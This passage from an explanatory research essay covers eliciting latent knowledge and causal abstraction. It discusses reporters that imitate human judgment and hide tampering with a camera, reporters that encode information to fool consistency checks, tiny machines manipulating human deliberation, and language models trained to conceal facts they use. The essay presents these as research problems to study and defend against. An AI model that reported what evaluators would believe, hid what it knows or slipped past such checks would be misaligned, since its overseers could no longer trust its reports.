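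The system can also return more than "error". Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, gives the example of a woman with a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. It's unclear whether a map should count her as sick, and he thinks it would be better for the AI to explain the ambiguity than to simply label her sick or healthy.

### Minds that move

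Other human variables have counterparts that don't stay in one place. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, an essay from 2025, starts with the glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life, so no fixed group of cells makes it up. A mind in an advanced civilization might run on neurons, move to artificial hardware, switch to different algorithms without changing its behavior, then travel to another star as a beam of light. Even the number of cells in a dog changes over time.

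Constructive abstraction can't handle these cases directly, because it assigns each human variable its own fixed cluster of AI variables. Looser definitions let τ depend on the whole state of the world, but τ would then need almost a separate rule for each form the mind could take. The essay suggests relying on what tends to occur together in worlds that are easy to summarize. For example, if a dog is present at one moment, the same dog is likely to be present at the next. A system could use such expectations to try different representations of new data until a familiar pattern appears. This is still a research problem. One commenter suggested starting with whatever stands out, such as all the cells that change over a thousand steps, which would at least reveal the trail of a glider in an otherwise empty world.

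A map that computes happiness from neurons is context-restricted, and may work well as long as every mind has neurons. If it returned a null value for a mind on other hardware, the AI system would give no weight to that mind's suffering. A map that recognized minds by how they function would avoid this, but it might treat a copy of a person as the same person. Some people would regard being copied as survival and others as replacement, and functional similarity can't settle which of them is right about what they value. Here too, it seems appropriate for the map to return an error and for the system to then ask a question.

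### Tiny machines

All these maps discard information even when they work as intended, and Christiano has considered whether that is dangerous in itself. In his example, an AI system plans to build tiny machines that have no counterpart in the human model. When the plan is translated into that model, its early stages look fine and people seem to be in control, even though the machines could easily overpower them and computers made of tiny machines are steering the future. People who ask whether they are free to think things through may get the wrong answer, because the machines are manipulating their thinking.

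Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem. He later tentatively concluded that it is probably manageable, unless something unrelated goes wrong first. He reasoned that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand.

The example of the patient with two strains supports his view. The patient has no concept of strains but understands that one drug is more likely than the other to leave them sick. If the AI system predicts the entire course of events with its own model and then translates the outcome, discarding the details does no harm, provided that τ captures everything the person values. Problems arise when the AI system translates only a snapshot and leaves people to predict the rest. A patient who hears only "you are sick" will expect to cough with probability 0.73, although the AI system may know that they have strain 2, for which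 the probability is 0.3. People who see a snapshot of the world with tiny machines can make the same mistake.

Christiano answers that people don't have to judge the whole future from a snapshot. They can ask the AI system to keep them safe, preserve their options and let them deliberate. Eventually they would learn about the machines and could judge whether they had really been in control. The machines could prevent this only by corrupting the deliberation, and that would have effects in human terms. For example, the machines might slightly bias events in people's brains that seem random, so that people choose to make more paperclips. People could object to randomness that keeps favoring paperclips without knowing how the machines cause it.

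He also considers an AI system that looks only a few weeks ahead when the harm will take decades. He argues that if the system is causing the harm, or could prevent it, it must be reasoning in some way about the long term, and we can ask for a translation of that reasoning. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI system must either understand why they will produce certain results or simulate them, and either would give us something to translate.

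This last step looks doubtful for systems shaped by trial and error. Training could favor a way of building machines that has harmful long-term effects, even if the system never represents them. There would then be no long-term reasoning to translate.

People also couldn't rely on noticing the bias themselves. If the machines shifted a choice from 50% to 50.1% in favor of paperclips, it would take about a million choices for the shift to reach two standard errors, and someone would have to be checking for a bias toward paperclips. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the AI system knowing about the bias and telling people while they still have the power to respond.

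The map can also miss things that people already value. Suppose the tiny machines run minds that suffer. People understand suffering and care about it, but a map that links suffering only to brains will miss it, and the suffering may never have any other effect that people would notice. Deliberation could fix this if people thought to ask about minds in unfamiliar places and the AI system's answer reflected what was actually there. An answer based on what people would conclude from their cameras and instruments would miss those minds, along with any machines that had tampered with the cameras.

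## Telling translation apart from imitation of human judgment

A map can be wrong even if it gives the right answer in every case people can check. The most worrying wrong map computes what a person would conclude from the evidence, while the right map computes what the AI model represents as true. Their answers differ only when the evidence misleads people, which is when people most need the right answer.

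### The diamond and the camera

The vault example from Christiano and colleagues shows how such a map could arise. The system that guards the diamond has a predictor, which takes the camera feed so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video. If a plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, the video can look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

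The predictor would have to represent the hack somehow to forecast the video from a hacked camera. Designers might therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They would train it on situations simple enough that people can be sure of the answers, and hope it stays accurate in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reads the diamond's location off the AI model's variables. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief has taken the diamond but a hacked camera still shows it, the translator answers "gone" and the simulator answers "safe".

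Christiano has also written the two as formulas. Let O_AI(s) be the observations that the AI model predicts in state s, O_H(h) the observations that the person expects in state h of the human model, and P_H the person's probabilities. Then:

direct translator: s → τ(s)

human simulator: s → P_H(h | O_H(h) = O_AI(s))

The simulator's formula depends on the AI's state only through O_AI(s), so if two states lead to the same observations, the simulator gives the same output for both, however different they are. The formula already models the person as reasoning perfectly from the evidence, so more careful people wouldn't remove the problem. If people mislabel training cases, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

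### Better training cases

One remedy is to have the cases labeled by someone who knows more than the observers. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training.

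But a reporter that makes the best possible inferences within the human model would check all hundred weaknesses and get these cases right. It would still miss an attack that relies on something no person knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the computer's memory.

AI assistants could improve the labels by teaching people more science, but a reporter might still be able to match those labels by imitating people instead of translating what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues point out that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can understand. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If explanation takes more computation, then with any given amount of it, the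 predictor will have learned things that even the best-informed people don't know.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

Since the two reporters can score identically, designers might penalize some feature of how the simulator computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues tried several such penalties and judged each by its worst case, rejecting it if it failed in even one plausible situation.

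A penalty on complexity should favor the translator over the simulator, unless the AI model is large enough to make the translator the more complex of the two. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, while the translator needs only a function for each human variable. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, and the translator may grow with the AI model. To count the people in a room, for example, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to bodies.

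Penalizing computation time may favor the translator, because it can look up results that the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work through the human model to answer even one question. The penalty helps only if the training questions require difficult inferences. Some inferences are nearly impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but neither reporter could make those. The translator may also be slow, since looking up an answer in an AI model with ten trillion variables could mean checking a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues consider this penalty more promising than most, because a clever choice of training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

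**Dependence on late variables.** The predictor computes the video last, and the simulator needs the video. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the rip will be visible. Penalizing reporters for using late variables should therefore favor the translator. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as either question is settled will finish early and report that the diamond is safe.

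A translator works with one particular predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. We could penalize reporters that work with many predictors, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check is simple if the predictor is easy to describe, as it would be if it applied a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms.

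**Inconsistency.** People could compare the reporter's answers in similar situations. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people can see it, the reporter is probably a simulator. A more elaborate simulator could compute answers that look consistent to people across all the situations they might compare. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some set of false but consistent answers always exists, and that how hard it is to find one depends mostly on the human model, though they say this argument is far from conclusive.

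These counterexamples show what could happen but don't establish how likely it is. Several of them need an AI model so large or so strange that translating from it is harder than simulating a person. A system trained on human writing might already have variables close to ours, in which case a simple complexity penalty could be enough. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

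### Whether causal abstraction separates the two

Causal abstraction instead compares how the answers change when someone changes the AI's state. Suppose a microphone records the patient's bedroom, and Recording is 1 if the microphone picks up coughing. Recording equals Sick unless someone silences the recording. The translator maps each state of the AI model to the pair (Sick, Recording). The simulator represents a person who hears only the recording and assumes it is accurate, so it maps each state to (Recording, Recording).

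| State of the AI model | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| no strain, recording normal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| strain 1, recording normal | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| no strain, recording silenced | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| strain 1, recording silenced | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

To tell the translator and the simulator apart, we introduce strain 1 in the AI model and silence the recording. The matching intervention on the human model is do(Sick = 1, Recording = 0), which gives (1, 0). The translator also gives (1, 0), but the simulator doesn't.

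This test works only because we already knew that introducing strain 1 makes the patient sick. If we instead use Beckers and Halpern's rule to derive the intervention map ω from τ, the simulator passes the test. The simulator translates every state with a silent recording as (0, 0), so the rule pairs our intervention with do(Sick = 0, Recording = 0). Under that intervention the human model also gives (0, 0), which matches the simulator's translation.

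Their definition still rejects the simulator because it also requires the map to be onto, and the simulator's map never yields (1, 0), a patient who is sick but silent.

A simulator can get around this requirement too. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the vault report, offered prizes for solutions to the problem and received 197 proposals. Some of them rewarded reporters whose answers vary even when the observations stay the same. *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed. The reporter picks one of the worlds the person would consider possible, with the probability the person would give it, without checking which one is real.

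In the patient example, suppose that tampering with the recording leaves a trace in the AI's state. When the trace is absent, the new simulator relies on the recording. When it is present, the simulator instead uses the number of dust particles in the room to report 28% of patients as sick, the usual rate. Its map is now onto. If we introduce strain 1 and silence the recording, both values of Sick are still possible, so the derived rule pairs this intervention with do(Recording = 0). The human model predicts that 28% of these patients are sick, and the simulator reports 28%, although all of them are sick.

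Introducing strain 1 alone would expose this simulator, because the derived rule pairs that intervention with doing nothing. But the correct map fails in the same way for a drug that removes only strain 1, so someone who excuses that failure might also excuse this one.

Following individual patients is a better check. For about 40% of them, silencing the recording changes the seeded simulator's output for Sick, while in the human model it changes nobody's health. The percentages match only because as many patients switch from sick to well as from well to sick. This is another reason to prefer definitions that match case by case.

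Abram Demski won one of the prizes for a test along these lines. We make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation, and ask the reporter other questions. A person then judges whether the new answers make sense together. The Alignment Research Center objects that there may be no fixed set of variables behind each answer, which makes it hard to say what to change. It also objects that a reporter that imitates human judgment could monitor part of the predictor's state for edits, read any edit as a coded description of an imaginary case, and report what a person would say about that case. Since a short code is a smaller change than a realistic one, such as adding an infection, the search for the smallest change would select the code, and the answers would then pass every check.

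A reporter seems unlikely to develop such a code unless its training included these tests. Designers could reduce the risk by using the tests only on reporters that have finished training, but then they couldn't train away any problems they found.

### Changes that people can describe

Christiano has proposed a similar constraint on the map itself. Consider changes that people can describe in words, such as "suppose the camera had turned slightly to the left". For each change t, let f_AI(t, s) be the AI's state after the change and f_H(t, h) the human model's state after it. The map should satisfy:

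τ(f_AI(t, s)) = f_H(t, τ(s))

This is the equation for causal abstraction with a wider range of changes. The motivation is that a simulator's answers change abruptly near a successful deception. Sam Marks, another prizewinner, imagined a thief who repeatedly puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second at first and half as long on each new attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the translator answers almost the same way, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe".

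Marks proposed penalizing such jumps. The Alignment Research Center replied that a small change in the predictor's state may not represent a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but reverses the meaning, so the translator's answers should jump.

Comparing described changes avoids measuring distance inside the predictor, but it requires f_AI. Christiano doubts that we can learn f_AI, because nobody can label what "the camera turned left" does to an unfamiliar internal state. The obvious way to learn it is to turn the state into observations, ask how a person would expect them to change, and look for an AI state that produces the changed observations. But then f_AI depends on the human simulator, so the equation no longer penalizes the simulator.

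An AI system that makes plans already predicts how its own actions change its state, so f_AI is available for those actions. The difficulty is with f_H. A full simulator, like the one in the vault, also takes the action into account, and would ignore a recording if the person knew that the action silenced it. So the simulator passes the test for actions people understand, and nobody can say what f_H should be for the others.

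Combining ordinary and strange cases looks more promising. We could find out which of the AI's variables make a patient sick in ordinary cases, where everyone agrees on the answer, and hold that part of ω fixed. Then we could set those variables the same way while the system takes an action that nobody understands. Whatever the action did to the recording would mislead a simulator but not the translator. This works only if the AI model represents sickness in the same place in both kinds of case, which the Alignment Research Center's objection about fixed variables calls into question.

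### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove that training on people's feedback can't be guaranteed to produce a translator. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally after every change to its environment. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the most probable value given the agent's own model and observations. A soccer referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy is honest but occasionally wrong. In almost all environments that meet their conditions, a capable enough agent whose observations settle the question is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem to train honesty.

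However, developers can't reward true answers about things they don't observe. They can instead have an evaluator, either a person or an automated process, reward answers that match its own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a broader version of the human simulator.

The two main theorems cover evaluators that make mistakes during training and evaluators that don't:

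- If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

In the patient example, suppose a faulty microphone goes silent whenever the room is humid, and the labelers mark the patients in those rooms as healthy. An agent that knows the humidity gets more reward by repeating the mistake. Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect.

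The proof for perfect evaluators compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The same behavior is best for both goals in training, so the method could produce an agent with either one. The paper's example is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, they don't determine whether the system will predict that code works or that the engineer would think it works. The difference matters when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

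The result for perfect evaluators shows that the risk exists, but not how large it is. That result depends on the training method favoring neither translation nor imitation, and the penalties in the vault report are attempts to make it favor translation. The result for predictable mistakes is more worrying in practice, because people's mistakes often follow patterns, and when they do, the agent does best by copying them.

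Because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, the translator has nothing to translate. The theorems therefore show that differences between the two models aren't the only source of the problem, and that solving the pointers problem wouldn't remove it. We can conclude less from them about models that differ. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer when the question concerns a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

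### Reading out what language models know

Experiments can't yet reproduce the vault, because researchers need to know the truth to score the answers. They have mostly studied the related question of whether we can extract information that a model contains but doesn't output.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice that fit the user's gender but denied knowing it. They mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples to keep this training from leaving an obvious mark on the model's internal activity. The most effective techniques in all three settings relied on writing the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Methods that read the model's internal state also helped, but less.

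*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) had similar results with Qwen3 models, whose developer trained them to conceal facts about sensitive topics. Writing the start of the reply, showing the model examples and training it to be honest all worked well. But in both experiments the models already had words for the hidden fact. Getting a model to finish a sentence wouldn't clearly help with the vault, where the most likely continuation might be whatever a person would say.

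Other methods look for truth directly in a network's internal activity. For example, researchers can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on that activity to separate true statements from false ones. Some methods look for answers that are consistent with one another, so they don't need labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used this approach to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, that version scored about as well as one trained with them. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

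The benchmarks behind such results may be too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 models pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. In some versions, the text mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods then lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The methods seem to pick up whatever stands out most to the model, and somebody's opinion stands out more than punctuation. This is a simple version of the simulator problem, because the answers shift toward what a person in the text believes.

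When Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual accuracy of a set of political claims, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead. They also tested the vault report's original plan, which was to train on easy questions and hope the training generalized to hard ones. They trained a probe to judge which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model and 0.67 with the smaller, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. So there is some transfer, but not enough to rely on for catching rare attacks, and without known answers nobody would notice the failures.

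A probe that classifies well may still not track what the model believes about the world. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answer, froze it, and continued the conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model settled on after the user's next message. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether probes can recover what a model normally says is true while it plays a character who denies it. The test keeps only questions the model normally answers correctly, so it can't cover things the model knows and people don't.

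*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. But it also found that the direction separating what people of a past era believed from what they considered false is nearly at right angles to the direction separating true from false. This is encouraging because a translator would need the network to represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true", and at least in this case it seems to. The researchers could find both directions because they already knew which of the old beliefs were false.

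Some newer tools produce text instead of a single reading. An activation oracle is a copy of a model trained further to answer questions about the original's internal activity, much like the reporter in the vault. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that these oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder has one part that turns the internal activity into a description and another that tries to reconstruct the activity from the description.

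Several entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prizes had proposed nearly the same thing, rewarding a reporter when its answers help another model guess the predictor's internal state. The counterexample was a reporter that could encode information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. A description that allows good reconstruction may therefore be false when people read it in the ordinary way.

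A description of a model's activations may also be uninformative. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could learn from the original input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses part of this concern with tests such as inferring a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. To check that the model can't simply state the answer, the paper asks it directly in 32 ways.

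The experiment that comes closest to testing whether a model becomes a translator or a simulator changes how the model is trained. One family of prize proposals would train a model to predict the judgments of better and better evaluators, with each judgment labeled by the evaluator's quality, and then ask it for the judgment of a perfect evaluator. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might behave badly when given the label for a perfect evaluator, because that label could never have occurred in training.

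In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small scale. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for wrongly agreeing varied with how suggestible the evaluator was, and a label in each prompt stated that suggestibility. After training, they set the label to zero, a value the model had never seen. It then agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The average combines six training runs in which the model learned to use the label and three in which it didn't.

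They also trained a model on politically slanted articles with the slant labeled, then asked it for an unbiased article. The labels raised its even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels reversed a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

The addition test was also easier than the vault. The evaluator's suggestibility ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and the basic reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and equal to the suggestibility for accepting it. Whenever the suggestibility label was below 1, the model already got more reward for being right. In the vault, no evaluator in training can detect the best tampering, so the model is never rewarded for reporting it, whatever the label.

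## Whether the existence of an abstraction map shows anything

Most definitions of causal abstraction specify what a map τ has to achieve but put few limits on how complicated it can be. A complicated map can do much of the computation itself. For example, if τ diagnoses patients from their records without using anything the AI has learned, it may pass every test of agreement and still give us no access to the AI's knowledge.

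Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every neural network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task.

### How one network can implement every algorithm

In this result, the network corresponds to the AI model and the algorithm to the human model. The algorithm is a causal model with an input, an output and intermediate variables. Interventions change the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, rather than anything about the patient.

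The test uses interchange interventions. We run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the value that part has on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers first recode each layer's activations with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They then assign a separate group of recoded variables to each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a reversible recoding preserves any abstraction that was already there. But if φ can be any reversible function, the recoding can also create new abstractions.

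The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, as texts and digital images do.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

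The second assumption is easier to satisfy than it looks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights satisfies it with probability 1. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found that no two produced the same activations.

To see how the proof works in a small case, suppose a network reads records that list strain 1, strain 2 and cough medicine as present or absent, and predicts whether the patient coughs. In the human model, a patient with either strain is Sick, and sick patients cough unless they take the medicine. The network has simply memorized the answer for each of the eight possible records.

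We number the records and let φ recode the activations for each record as a pair of numbers, both equal to the record's number. The first number stands for Sick, and τ looks up whether that record contains a strain. If we put Sick from record 5 into record 2, we get the pair (5, 2), which no record produces. There are 56 mixed pairs like this. For each one, we work out what the human model predicts, then choose φ so that the pair corresponds to unused activations that make the network predict the same thing. All 64 interchange interventions then pass, although the network has no variable for sickness.

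The full proof does this layer by layer. A single real number can identify any input on an infinite list, and the unused activations never run out because infinitely many of them lead to each output.

The same construction works for absurd algorithms. Suppose the records also include birthdays. One algorithm predicts coughs correctly but has a variable for whether the birthday falls on an even date. If someone changes only that variable, the algorithm reverses its prediction. It gives the right answer for every actual record, so by the theorem the network implements it.

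### Maps for networks that can't do the task

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They measured how often, after an interchange intervention, the network gave the output the algorithm predicted.

In one task, a small network sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Guessing gives 50%. With linear maps, which here only rotate or reflect the activation space, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for two algorithms that compare the items in a pair. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks about where the network stores the comparisons. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

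The other main task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the network should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, only the two largest learn this task. But nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. They also matched the algorithm to trained versions of the two smallest models, though less accurately.

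These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The likely explanation is that an untrained network still preserves its input, so a powerful map can recover the sentence and compute the answer itself.

Training didn't always find a map. For one algorithm for the matching task, which just copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map never exceeded 55%, even on the 1.28 million examples it was trained on. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set.

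### Why restricting maps to linear ones is not an easy answer

One response is to allow only linear maps, where each recoded variable is a weighted sum of activations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store information in a form weighted sums can extract. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, board games, grammar and many other tasks.

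But some networks store information in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, describes small networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to encode a symbol and the vector's size to encode the symbol's position in the sequence, so several symbols can share the same dimensions. In 2025, Geiger and his coauthors knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, though they cited some variables that need several dimensions.

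A failed linear search is therefore hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in two versions of a model that does four-digit addition. The best rotations found worked for 1 of 64 new problem pairs in one version and 8 of 64 in the other. Accuracy was almost as low on the examples used to choose the rotations, so the search didn't find a good map even for those examples. The models may have no variable for the carried digit, or they may have one that a rotation can't isolate.

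Sutter and colleagues describe this dilemma. Linear maps can miss real structure, but unrestricted maps find structure that isn't there, and we have no principled way to decide how much to restrict the map. They note that the same problem came up in an earlier debate about probes and was never settled.

Sutter and colleagues' data seem to favor linear maps. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. But the researchers say they can't give a formal reason to prefer the map that follows the model's performance, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

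### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims that an object runs a program are trivial. David Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new theorem is stronger than the old arguments because its maps pass a causal test.

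Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted recodings, and that choosing this class also means choosing which interventions count. Their example is a circuit for the matching task. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from the four items. It never compares the second pair by itself. We can still define "the second pair matches" as "the final answer equals the first comparison", and this recoding is reversible.

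Under the recoding, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. But setting the circuit's variable for the first pair has no effect on its answer. To carry out the algorithm's intervention "the first pair matches", we also have to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Someone who doesn't count rewiring as a legitimate intervention can deny that the circuit implements the algorithm.

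They then ask when part of a system represents something. On the account they use, the part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. This last condition counts against choosing the map with the best fit. Suppose an AI system mistakes one harmless infection for a dangerous one. We could define Sick to include that mistake and get a perfect match, but then the AI could never be wrong about who is sick. A simpler map with a slightly worse fit would let us say that the AI has misdiagnosed someone.

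Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that unrestricted maps give a legitimate but minimal notion of implementation. Such a map lets us control the network's output in the algorithm's terms, but it may explain very little, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, if a child solves the matching task for shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the child to solve it for arrows too.

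Even the ability to control the network is of little use for learning a variable's value. In the example with eight records, setting Sick to 0 makes the network predict that the patient won't cough, but it gives us no evidence about the patient's health.

Generalization does better at separating trained from untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that could contain names from the training set. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained network. For the trained one, nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps fairly well. This result covers only one model and task. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the maps in these experiments were very hard to learn. Training the maps did fail in several cases. Besides the two already described, it produced no good map for one of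 five versions of the largest Pythia model, each trained from a different random start, but it produced a perfect map for the other four.

### Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there

A more recent paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case for linearity by showing that linear maps can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like one causal variable. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and pushing the activations along the other changes the output.

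Their thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and nothing else in the model uses it. Let g be the neuron's value, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n be the model's position along the direction that controls the verb, where negative means "is" and positive means "are". A linear map can recode these as a = g + n and b = g. For a sentence about one man, suppose g = −1 and n = −1, so a = −2 and b = −1. For a sentence about one woman, g = 1 and n = −1, so a = 0. If we set a to 0 in the man's sentence and convert back, we get n = a − b = 1, and the model writes "are". The subject's gender now appears to control whether the verb is plural.

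They prove this is possible whenever the inputs form groups that are tight and far enough apart, relative to how far the swap must move the output. A version of the result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found a case that could mislead a researcher. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, when the model adds 27 and 64, replacing its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations can't locate such a variable, but a map that also stretches and skews two of the rotated dimensions can. When the researchers removed those two dimensions, the model still did ordinary addition with 98.8% accuracy. The same signal could also change answers by amounts other than ten.

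Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop isn't conclusive. The direction that separated the problems was also at right angles to the one that changed the answers, which adds to the evidence. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. *Parasite Features* also allows that the model may have a real carry variable in nonlinear form.

### A map that works out "sick" by itself

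The map in the triviality proof recovers the network's input and runs the algorithm on it. If the algorithm is a person's model of health, the map is very close to the human simulator.

Suppose the person judges sickness by a throat swab that detects strains 1 and 2, while the AI system also uses blood tests. One map is based on the AI's variables for infection, and another applies the swab rule. The two maps agree on every patient until strain 3 appears, which the swab misses. The AI may learn to track strain 3 and predict those patients' coughs correctly. The swab map would still classify them as well and assign them a utility of 0, so a drug that cured them would appear to have no effect.

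We can't fix this by requiring the map to compute nothing. The AI in this example has no variable for Sick, so the map has to contain a rule such as "sick if any of these infections is present". A researcher who asks whether a network implements an algorithm has good reason to worry when the map does the computing, but translating values always takes some computing. The important question is whether the AI has worked out the facts that the map uses, and each of the usual restrictions on maps checks this only indirectly.

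| Restriction | What it excludes | Reason to accept it | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | maps that compute complicated combinations themselves | later layers read earlier ones largely through weighted sums | parasite features |
| Simplicity | lookup tables and long diagnostic procedures | a short map has little room for knowledge of its own | the swab rule |
| Generalization | maps fitted to particular inputs | an AI system will consider plans nobody has seen | rules that fail only where people can't check |
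| Natural latent conditions | variables that depend on a single observation | any model that mediates between the same observables fixes the variable | maps that work from the raw observations |

Requiring the map to be linear is useful when the variable is hard to compute. A weighted sum with a cutoff can't determine whether two binary items match, so if a linear map can recover the comparison from a network that received the items as separate bits, the network probably made the comparison. But a weighted sum can easily determine whether either of two strains is present, so for simple concepts the requirement gives little assurance that the network did the computation. It may also rule out correct maps for complicated concepts, such as whether someone is living a good life.

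We could also limit how much a linear map amplifies. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does this for both the map that reads a variable and the map that writes it back. Applying that limit to a reversible map and its inverse leaves only rotations and reflections. That would exclude the map used to find the carry variable, but not every parasite feature.

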